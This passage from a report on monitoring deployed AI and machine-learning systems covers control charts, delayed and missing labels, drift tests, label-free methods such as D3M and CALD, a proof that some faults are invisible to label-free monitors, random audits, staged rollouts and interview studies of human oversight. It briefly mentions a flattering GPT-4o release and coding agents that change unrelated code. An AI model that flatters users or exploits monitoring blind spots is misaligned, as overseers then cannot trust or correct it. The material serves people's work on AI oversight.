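A Shewhart chart, an older alternative, tests each batch separately. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from normal. With 200 checked claims a week, an alarm takes at least 17 wrong marks. At an error rate of 8 percent, the average week would have 16, so more than half of all weeks would pass without an alarm, and near misses would not count toward an alarm in later weeks.

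Hospitals use similar charts for patient outcomes, with two complications that will also affect AI monitoring. Patients differ in risk, so a death should count for more if the patient was expected to live. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* gives a formula for weights that can account for each patient's expected risk. Hospitals also differ in size, and a large one has more chances of a false alarm each year. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* therefore simulates each hospital's results and sets that hospital's alarm line to give a chosen probability of a false alarm. The results can look unfair, since one large hospital passed with adverse events in a third of its cases, while a smaller one set off an alarm at 29 percent.

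### Late, missing and altered answers

All of this assumes that the office learns whether each decision was right, but it often learns too late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical waits of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, while reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. No chart can shorten this wait, so a lender that waits two years for outcomes could approve two years of bad loans before S began to move.

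The lender could count outcomes as they arrive, but the early ones are not typical. A borrower can default in the third month, but a two-year loan repaid on schedule is not fully repaid until the end of the second year. After six months, almost every known outcome would be a default. The lender would do better to compare loans of the same age, for example by counting how many of this spring's and last spring's borrowers defaulted within six months. Outcomes can also take longer to arrive for some groups than for others. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) gives the example of a power cut in one New York neighbourhood that stops its taxi meters from uploading data. Until the power returns, the city's accuracy figure excludes that neighbourhood.

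Some decisions never produce an outcome to check. A lender, for example, can learn whether applicants would repay only if it approves them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives an example from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 337,277 were refused and 53,367 became loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 ended in default. The default rate among those loans was 16 percent, but if LendingClub had approved everyone, the rate could in principle have been anything from 2 to 89 percent.

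A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a chart of defaults can show that its model wrongly approves people but not that it wrongly refuses them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants give systematically wrong estimates of a credit model's accuracy and fairness across all applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that the same missing data affects courts and plaintiffs who want to know whether a lender could have used a fairer model.

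Retraining can make the gap permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case where the model accepts only one type of person and everyone it accepts has the same outcome. The new data then contain nothing about anyone else, so they give no reason to change the rule.

The same problem is harsher in medicine, where if doctors stop treating a patient they expect not to recover, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates such patients separately, using experts' guesses about what would have happened to them and ordinary measures of accuracy for everyone else. The guesses are imperfect, and experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism may confirm their mistakes. The paper also mentions a method that uses differences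 between decision-makers. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the outcomes of people released by a lenient judge show what might have happened to some of those whom a strict judge keeps in jail.

Finally, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. When the hospital's nurse prevents a return that the model predicted, her success appears as a model error on a chart that compares predictions with outcomes.

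*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives conditions under which a monitor can ignore this effect. One is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat doesn't depend on their true risk of the outcome, in which case the hospital could monitor only untreated patients. Another is that treatment distorts the figures by a constant amount over time, so that any change still indicates a fault. Both conditions are hard to meet. A good nurse treats people partly because of things that aren't in the record, and hiring a second nurse changes the amount of distortion. Monitoring only untreated patients also misses any fault that affects only people whom the nurse always phones.

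### Looking for trouble without answers

Even when the correct answers arrive late or never, the incoming cases and the model's scores are available immediately. Engineers often lack the correct answers, so they use changes in the cases and scores as a stand-in for accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 academic and industry publications (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025).

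The simplest tests compare incoming data with training data, one column at a time. A common measure in lending, the population stability index, sorts cases into bands and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) across the bands. Suppose patients over 70 made up 20 percent of the hospital's training data and now make up 40 percent. The index is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.196. Solozobov notes that many companies treat 0.2 as the alarm level, so this doubling would fall just short of it. Whether the shift is a problem depends on how well the model performs on elderly patients, which the index does not measure.

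Drift tests raise far too many alarms. Testing each of a model's 1,000 input columns at the 5 percent level will produce about 50 alarms when nothing has changed. Shankar and Parameswaran warn that in a large dataset even trivial changes become statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice.

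A standard test of whether two sets of data differ can raise an alarm even when the change does little or no harm to a model's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) examined 14 datasets in which the incoming cases differed from the familiar ones. The change did little or no harm in seven of them, yet the test raised an alarm every time on five of those seven, including one where accuracy had risen by 9 points. The test also caught at least 91 percent of the changes in six of the seven datasets where the change was harmful, but this does not show that it can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, because it raised alarms for most of both.

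A change detected by monitoring may reflect a real change in the population or a fault in the data. Suppose the share of patients taking a certain blood thinner falls from 3 percent to zero. Doctors may have stopped prescribing the drug, which calls for new training data, or an update may have dropped its code from the medication list, which calls for a repair. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose recreating the observed change in old cases with known answers. An engineer could delete the drug's code from last year's records, for example, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In experiments with simulated faults, distinguishing population changes from data faults generally improved estimates of how accurate the model currently was and how much a repair would help.

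### Estimating accuracy from old results or from confidence

Drift tests measure change but not accuracy. An overseer can estimate accuracy by assuming that the model is still as accurate as before within each group and adjusting for the new mix of groups. Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate this with a model that predicts which taxi passengers will tip generously. If the model was right for 80 percent of training rides in the Financial District and 50 percent in Midtown, and the live data contain 100 Financial District rides and 500 Midtown rides, its estimated accuracy is (80 + 250)/600, or 55 percent. Smaller groups can capture more of the change, but some will contain too few earlier cases to give a reliable estimate.

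Another approach uses the model's own confidence. Suppose a lender's model gives 300 of 1,000 applicants a score of 0.8, meaning an 80 percent chance of default, and the other 700 a score of 0.1. It predicts that the 300 will default and the 700 will repay. If the scores are well calibrated, it should be right about 240 of the first group and 630 of the second. Its estimated accuracy is 87 percent, and the lender can calculate this on the day the applications arrive. (For simplicity, the example assumes that the lender approves everyone for the time being and uses the scores only to set interest rates.)

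Monitoring based on a model's confidence scores works only while those scores stay calibrated, and a fault may change their calibration. If the model is overconfident, its scores will overstate its accuracy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that label-free monitors need assumptions about calibration to guarantee a low false alarm rate, and that these assumptions are hard to check.

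### Disagreement between models

A more sophisticated approach is to check whether other models that fit the old data equally well make the same predictions about the new cases. Suppose ten engineers each train a model on patients aged 18 to 52, and all ten models are about equally accurate. The models will mostly agree about a typical 40-year-old, but they may give ten different answers about an 85-year-old because their training data included no one that old. Overseers can then tell that at least some of the models are wrong without knowing the right answer.

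Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a method called D3M. Instead of training many models, they train one whose last layer contains a range of plausible settings. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It takes a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on, and draws 5,000 sets of alternative predictions.
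2. It measures how often each set disagrees with the model's average prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate.
3. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
4. After release, it does the same with each batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, 90 percent of the normal ones.

The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model was known to perform worse on the new cases. The first used data from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary for training and from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach for testing. The second used photographs of animals and vehicles for training and a newer set, which other researchers had collected in nearly the same way, for testing. The third used images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently. The table gives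 the share of batches in which D3M detected the change.

| New cases in a batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 cases, D3M detected nearly every change. But these rates somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers counted only runs in which the monitor raised false alarms on less than 10 percent of familiar batches, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. They also chose settings that did well at detecting the change, which a hospital could not do for a change that hasn't happened yet. With small batches, the results varied widely between runs. With only 50 cases, a simpler test, which trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, detected 98 percent of the changes among heart patients.

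D3M is meant to avoid raising alarms about harmless changes. The researchers tested this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's performance barely declined from 2018 onwards, and D3M raised few alarms, while some other methods raised many more. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance dropped and all the methods raised alarms.

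*When to Trust a PFN*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes CALD, a method for models that make predictions from tables of data without any training on the specific task. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions about the new cases while still predicting a small set of familiar cases correctly. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the familiar ones, so if the model can easily meet both, the new cases are probably of a different kind. With the better of two models for each dataset, CALD caught at least 99 percent of the changes in six of the seven datasets with harmful changes and 71 percent in the other. It flagged harmless changes less often than most rival methods, but on two datasets, about bank marketing and diabetes, it raised a false alarm nearly every time.

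The researchers then tried raising an alarm only if the model's confidence had also dropped. In a test with one of the models, the share of harmless batches that passed without an alarm rose from 50 to 83 percent, while detection of harmful changes fell only from 80 to 77 percent. However, this method misses harmful changes when an overconfident model's confidence does not drop.

### A proof that some faults are invisible

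D3M's guarantees assume that the right answer for any given case has not changed. Any label-free method provably needs some assumption of this kind.

Let D stand for everything the monitor can see: the incoming cases, the model's scores, any stored data from before release, and any random numbers the monitor uses. The monitor is a rule that turns D into either an alarm or silence. Now imagine two worlds. In world A, the right answers depend on the cases as they always have. In world B, the right answers have changed, but the same kinds of case arrive equally often. The model calculates its scores from the cases alone, so the scores are also the same. Every possible D is therefore equally likely in both worlds:

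if P_A(D) = P_B(D) for every D, then P_A(alarm) = P_B(alarm).

If the designers set the false alarm rate at 5 percent, the monitor will also detect the fault 5 percent of the time. This is true for any number of cases, so checking a million cases is no better than checking ten. The proof also doesn't depend on what the monitor calculates, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

The lender's 1,000 applicants show how large such a fault can be. Again, 300 of them score 0.8 and 700 score 0.1, and the estimated accuracy is 87 percent. Suppose the government now helps people who fall behind on their payments, so that only 60 of the 300 default instead of 240, while 70 of the 700 still default. The model is right about 60 people in the first group and 630 in the second, so its true accuracy is 69 percent. Because the applications and scores look the same as before, the estimate stays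 at 87 percent, as it would even if every prediction were wrong.

Experiments agree with the proof. Solozobov changed the outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million Lending Club loans but left the borrowers' data alone, and four measures of drift did not change. Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD by swapping the right answers in ten datasets, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, CALD was no better at telling the altered data from normal data than when nothing had changed. It did better on the tenth only because the way the altered sample was drawn had also slightly changed the mix of cases.

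That exception suggests label-free monitoring can still be useful, because real changes in the correct answers usually come with changes in the inputs. A recession makes people default more often, but it also changes who applies for loans and how much they ask for, and a drift test can detect those changes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes drift in the answers alone, which can't be detected without labels, from mixed drift, which can. The proof also applies only to the data the monitor receives. If the lender adds a new source, such as missed first payments, the monitor may be able to distinguish the two worlds.

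Even a monitor with access to the correct answers can miss changes in the data if it keeps only a summary of those answers. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes that leave a monitor's scores exactly the same because each answer still fits its prediction as well as before. Such changes may be harmless, since the predictions are no worse. But a benefits office could not tell from its error rate alone that its claimants had become much older.

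### Checking a random sample

The surest way to find an invisible fault is a random audit. The office picks decisions at random and establishes the right answer for each, regardless of the model's output or the caseworker's judgment. The caseworker who phones randomly chosen claimants is already doing this. An audit will detect a change in the right answers even if the cases stay the same.

An audit can also fill the gap in the data left by refusals. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants but approves 200 of them at random. If 150 of the 200 repay, about 75 percent of all 10,000 would probably have repaid, give or take 6 points. The lender loses money on the other 50, but without the random approvals it would have no direct evidence about the people it turns away. But a court could hardly release defendants at random, and a hospital would hesitate to withhold the nurse's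 phone calls from patients at high risk.

Checking decisions is expensive, so it helps to choose the cases well. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) proposes a method for systems that rarely err and companies that can make few checks. The method checks more of the cases where errors are likely, then corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a system is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 decisions and gets 10 percent of these wrong, but only 0.5 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.45 percent. With 200 random checks, the typical error of the estimate is 0.85 percentage points. With 64 checks among the unsure decisions and 136 among the rest, it is 0.66 points. Random checking would need about 330 checks to be as accurate.

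A systematic fault often lies in decisions the system is sure about, such as the model's low scores for the villagers. Offices should therefore check some of those decisions as well as the doubtful ones.

Another way to save effort is to let an AI do most of the checking and use people to correct its estimate of the error rate. Suppose an AI checker examines 1,500 decisions and finds that 5 percent are wrong. People check another 100 decisions and find 9 errors, while the AI checker finds only 5 among the same 100. The AI seems to miss 4 errors in every 100 decisions, so the corrected estimate is 9 percent. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor on this principle. It does not require an accurate AI checker, because a bad checker only makes the estimate less precise.

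In the image experiment, the monitor received one true answer and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true answers raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any true answers raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the combined monitor raised an alarm about 30 steps earlier than the one that used only the true answers. Better AI checkers shortened the delay further, but the combined monitor's gain over using only the true answers was modest in both cases.

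### Staged rollouts and tests on the live system

When the fault comes from an update, the office can compare the new version with the old one. In a staged rollout, the new version handles a small share of cases at first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the benefits office gives a new version 10 percent of its 1,000 daily claims, and its caseworkers concentrate their 50 daily checks on these. If the update doubles the error rate, a chart with its line at 5 will take about four days to signal the change. By then, the update will have caused about 14 additional wrong marks, compared with about 140 in a full release.

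If the office assigns claims to the old and new versions by lottery, it can also compare the two groups directly. A flood or a change in the law would affect both groups, so a difference between them points to the update. Random assignment helps even when predictions change outcomes. A hospital could randomly assign half its wards to a retrained model and compare how many patients return in each half. This would show whether the new model leads to better care, although the nurse's calls distort the measured accuracy of both models.

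A staged rollout can't reveal a fault that the old and new versions share, or one that appears only months later. What it reveals also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o relied partly on users' approval, which flattery increases.

A new version can also run in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Solozobov describes how Adyen, a payments company, runs "ghost" models this way and watches for differences from the live model. Since both versions receive the same cases, the comparison needs no ground truth. If the hospital runs an update on 1,000 patients and the scores change for only 30, all of whom take the same blood thinner, an engineer will know to examine how the two versions handle that drug, but she will still have to work out which version is right.

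Some faults come from the pipeline around the model. Engineers can find them by regularly sending fixed cases with known answers through the live system. A conventional risk model gives the same patient data the same score every time, so a single changed score proves that something in the pipeline has changed. A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so its developers need many tests to distinguish a fault from chance.

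Even tests that take the same route as real requests can miss a rare fault for a few days. If a routing error affects 0.8 percent of requests, as the one at Anthropic did at first, a nightly set of 50 tests has a 33 percent chance of hitting it on any given night and a 94 percent chance within a week. Fixed test cases also become outdated. A set of imaginary patients from before the flu wave or the new home-care service will keep getting the expected scores while the model gets worse for real patients.

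### Which method can catch which fault

Errors in defining what an algorithm should predict are the hardest to detect by monitoring, because most monitoring uses the same definition. For the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, a CUSUM chart based on costs would have stayed low for years, and a random audit would have confirmed that the costs were correct. An auditor would have needed a separate measure of illness, and nobody will pay for a separate measure until they suspect the definition is wrong.

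In the table, "label-free tests" include drift tests, confidence-based estimates and disagreement between models.

| Fault | Chart of known outcomes | Label-free tests | Random audit | Staged rollout or shadow mode | Fixed cases on the live system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update drops an input | Yes, once outcomes arrive | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a test case uses that input |
| A server sometimes gives wrong answers | If errors are frequent | Rarely | If errors are frequent | Only if the new version causes it | Yes, if tests reach that server |
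| New kinds of case arrive | Yes, once outcomes arrive | Often, but with false alarms | Yes | No | No |
| The same cases have new answers | Yes, once outcomes arrive | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model wrongly refuses people | No | No | Only if some refused people get approval | Only if the versions refuse different people | No |
| Acting on predictions changes the outcomes | Misleading | No | Only if some cases go untreated | Yes, if it compares what happens to people | No |
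| The target is the wrong quantity | No | No | Only with a different source for the right answer | Only if it measures something other than the target | No |

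## What teams say they do to oversee and monitor AI

To learn how organisations oversee and monitor AI in practice, researchers have interviewed people who build and run AI systems, collected their complaints at workshops and read the papers they publish.

Teams were finding faults late well before today's chatbots. For a 2019 study of fairness in commercial machine learning, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. The interviewees often found serious fairness problems only after release. In 2022, Shreya Shankar and colleagues published interviews with 18 engineers who run models in production. The engineers said success depended on trying out ideas quickly, catching errors early and keeping track of versions. Returning to an older version can limit the damage once somebody notices a fault, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o, but keeping old versions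 doesn't help people detect faults.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues consulted a much larger group for their NIST report of March 2026. In April and May 2025, they held three online workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, who listed the gaps, barriers and open questions they saw in monitoring. Two reviewers then sorted these remarks by theme, along with excerpts from 87 papers. Anyone asked to list barriers will name some, and the report doesn't include a count of how many organisations face each one, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

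In judging whether a system still works, participants seemed less worried about what to measure than about how to measure it. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and another asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline. Without a baseline, the benefits office needs more than four times as many checked claims to notice that errors have doubled. Half of those claims must date from before the update, so the office can't collect them afterwards unless the old claims are still on file. A third asked what happens to drift measurement when monitoring quickly leads to interventions. The hospital faces this problem whenever the nurse's calls prevent the returns the model predicted.

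Participants also complained that they lacked good ground truth. The problem is worse for systems that write text, because there is often no reliable reference to check their answers against. The hospital learns within thirty days whether most of its patients came back, but it may never find out that an AI-written summary left out an allergy.

The research literature helps with some parts of monitoring more than others. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 publications, 100 from academic research and 36 from blogs, white papers and similar material. The publications covered data, model behaviour, infrastructure and responsible use, but technical matters such as accuracy and drift received far more attention than responsible use, where methods were less mature. Naveed and colleagues also found that publications often overlook the challenges practitioners face. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare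 AI*, a review of other reviews, leaves to future research how to audit a model's calibration and subgroup performance when correct answers are late or scarce, and the fault that affects the villagers is a problem of this kind.

Even when the necessary information exists, it may be scattered. Workshop participants said it was difficult to keep logs for systems that run across many machines and suppliers. In the hypothetical hospital, the supplier might keep the scores, the hospital might keep the admissions records, and the nurse might keep a spreadsheet of her calls. The analyst would have to match all three to check whether patients with low scores came back. One participant said "we just don't have visibility" into what outside suppliers' applications do with data. Privacy law can also prevent companies from sharing logs, and an employer may have no log at all when employees use AI through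 personal accounts.

Participants found it hard to hire qualified experts or train existing staff, and one warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". An organisation with such blind spots would struggle to describe them to NIST. The organisers also invited only people with insight into monitoring to the two smaller workshops, so organisations that do no monitoring were probably underrepresented.

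Some of the obstacles are commercial. Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents or to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for. One participant also complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on human subjects. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Relying on the override rate is one example.

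Human review becomes harder to maintain as a system gains users. Participants asked how to divide the work between people who label outputs and AI models that judge them. They expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Someone must also be able to act on the problems reviewers find. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For example, the tribunal that rejected the Robodebt calculations could not stop the scheme.

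### What developers check and skip

Interviews can show in more detail how individuals divide their attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. They recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from those contacts, and spoke to each for about an hour in July and August 2025. They chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, and expected others to have more trouble. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents for work every day.

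Developers described doing much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some spent a long time on settings and instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the defaults. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

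The developers rarely watched the agent at work. Most never chose to read its reasoning, and the rest read it only briefly. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop the run, rewrite the request and start again. The light oversight was partly reasonable, because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. It would be riskier with an agent that works alone for hours.

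Developers did most of their checking after the agent wrote the code, and how much they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Corrections meant more checking, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, and the developer then had to read everything again.

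To cope, developers used four rules of thumb. They assumed that:

- the agent had followed its plan;
- code that passed its tests was correct;
- a quick look would reveal any problems;
- they could reasonably trust the agent on unfamiliar matters.

The gym program from the earlier experiment, which left out refunds, shows how one fault could get past all four. The plan might correctly include the step "calculate each member's balance from charges and refunds" even though the code omits refunds. The tests would pass if none of them included a refund. One developer checked the names and inputs of functions before submitting code, but these look the same whether or not a function subtracts refunds. And a developer who had never worked on billing might not know to check refunds.

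One participant thought developers could stop reading code if people took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. This would be sound if anyone could give that guarantee, but tests can contain the same mistake as the program, as the hypothetical hospital's test file did.

Another participant gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent is wrong on 10 percent of tasks and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 percent. But if, at the same error rate, half of each agent's errors come from gaps in the request, both will be wrong on about 5.3 percent. Checking for agreement would then filter out most of the random errors but leave nearly all the systematic ones.

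Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since a full check can take more time than it saves when errors are rare. But the interviews don't measure how many faults the rules let through. Developers who admit that they don't read the agent's reasoning are fairly believable, because professionals have little reason to understate their diligence. Their belief that a review succeeded is much weaker evidence, because people can't report errors they never noticed. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines of code "looked legit". The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed.

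### Twelve clinical deployments

Published accounts of AI in hospitals suggest that doctors have less of a role after release than before it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article does not name the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

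The article's claim that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" also goes further than this finding allows. A paper about how a team built and tested a model may leave out what happened later, or may appear before there is anything to report. Suppose half of all hospitals have a formal mechanism, but only one in ten papers from those hospitals mentions it. The chance that none of 12 papers would mention a mechanism is then 0.95^12, or 54 percent. If nine in ten such papers mentioned it, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. The finding therefore means little until somebody learns how often papers describe existing mechanisms, for example by phoning the 12 hospitals.

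If nobody has described a mechanism, other hospitals can't copy it and researchers can't test whether it catches faults.

Some teams do describe a monitoring process. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which clinicians who read medical images can rate any of the AI's outputs, and a bad rating opens a questionnaire about the reason. The platform also records each input and output, the model version and what the clinician did. The ratings will catch only errors that a clinician recognises, but the logs could reveal a change in the incoming images even if every clinician was satisfied with the outputs.

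Direct evidence from hospitals' preparations is thin, but it also suggests that monitoring gets less attention than other tasks. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* introduces a checklist for providers in Britain's National Health Service and applies it retrospectively to two AI deployments. When the systems or their pilots started, the items on data governance and purchasing were more complete than those on staff readiness, local testing, monitoring, and rules for stopping the system. The researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would agree on the scores, and two deployments can't represent a whole health service. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a hospital needs a contract to buy a system, but can start using it without rules for when to stop.

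### Where to spend human attention

Teams that can't check everything can either help people get better at continuous oversight or ask them to check less. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better support. They say nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail before release, because agents are meant to choose their own steps. Testing long sequences of actions is also expensive, and checking only the final output can miss harm the agent did along the way. Someone therefore has to oversee the agent while it works, a stage the developers in the interviews mostly skipped.

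Mitchell and colleagues argue that current products make oversight very difficult. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. They argue that long use also weakens users' judgement. Companies also train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could affect later versions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and design screens that help users regain an overview. They want employers to rotate overseers, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue.

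Part of their evidence comes from the interviews with developers, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The interviews also can't show that using agents made anyone a worse overseer, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once. One participant described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level", but the reason given was that somebody else had written it, which could be just as true of a colleague's code.

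The opposing view is that people should review only selected decisions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws lessons from 350,000 AI coaching conversations between therapy sessions, warns that clinicians who had to review every message would tire and make mistakes, but that occasional, unplanned reviews would probably miss important failures. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests matching oversight to clinical risk. Staff might only audit administrative tasks afterwards, but would have stronger controls before a diagnosis or treatment takes effect. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a "human-on-the-loop" approach, in which the AI acts without prior approval but refers cases that meet set criteria for uncertainty, and staff review selected actions later.

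Another option is to give more scrutiny to AI tasks that reach more people. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system that let clinicians write their own tasks for an AI that searches patients' records. Staff used 752 such tasks 15,322 times, or about 20 times each on average. Only two tasks had completed the central review for use across the organisation. This is not necessarily negligent, since an error in a task that one specialist runs twice does limited harm. The paper argues that tighter restrictions pushed clinicians to develop tasks in personal documents that nobody monitored. It recommends logging everything and reviewing tasks in proportion to their reach. But the follow-up after system-wide access lasted only 29 days, which is a short time to find out whether an unreviewed task was regularly wrong.

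In the benefits office, selecting which claims to review could help a caseworker catch more than three times as many errors while reviewing a tenth as many claims. Suppose the AI marks 40 of 1,000 claims wrongly, and a filter for unusual claims picks out 100 that include 20 of the errors. A caseworker with the same ability as before, who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, should catch about 6 percent of the errors when reviewing all 1,000 claims, or roughly two. When reviewing only the selected claims, a fifth of which are marked wrongly, the same caseworker should be more suspicious and catch about 39 percent of the errors among them, or roughly eight.

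All of this depends on the filter finding the errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that reviewers check flagged cases instead of a fixed share, and its triggers include rare, atypical and urgent cases. The villagers, whose low scores look ordinary, would often meet none of these criteria. The paper also recommends that clinicians judge cases before the AI or in parallel with it, and treat disagreement as a warning. That would help if the nurse knew about the other hospital, but she would probably agree with the model if she relied on the same admissions file.

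To guard against this, the paper recommends monitoring how often the clinician and the model are both wrong. Finding cases where they make the same mistake takes a random audit, because there is no disagreement to prompt a review. The paper's governance plan also addresses the workshop participant's question about who can act: it gives named people the power to pause the tool and requires them to order a new audit after any major update.

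The benefits office could combine an audit with the filter by reserving some of its checks for random claims. Suppose an update adds wrong marks to 2 percent of all claims, none of which looks unusual. A caseworker who reviews only the 100 claims the filter picks from each batch of 1,000 will never see one. If 20 of the 100 checks go to random claims instead, and the caseworker phones those claimants for the right answers, the caseworker has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one example per batch and a 96 percent chance within eight batches. However, the caseworker would miss one or two of the eight errors they would otherwise have caught in each batch. The random claims would also help the caseworker remember what a normal claim looks like, which they might forget if they saw only strange ones.
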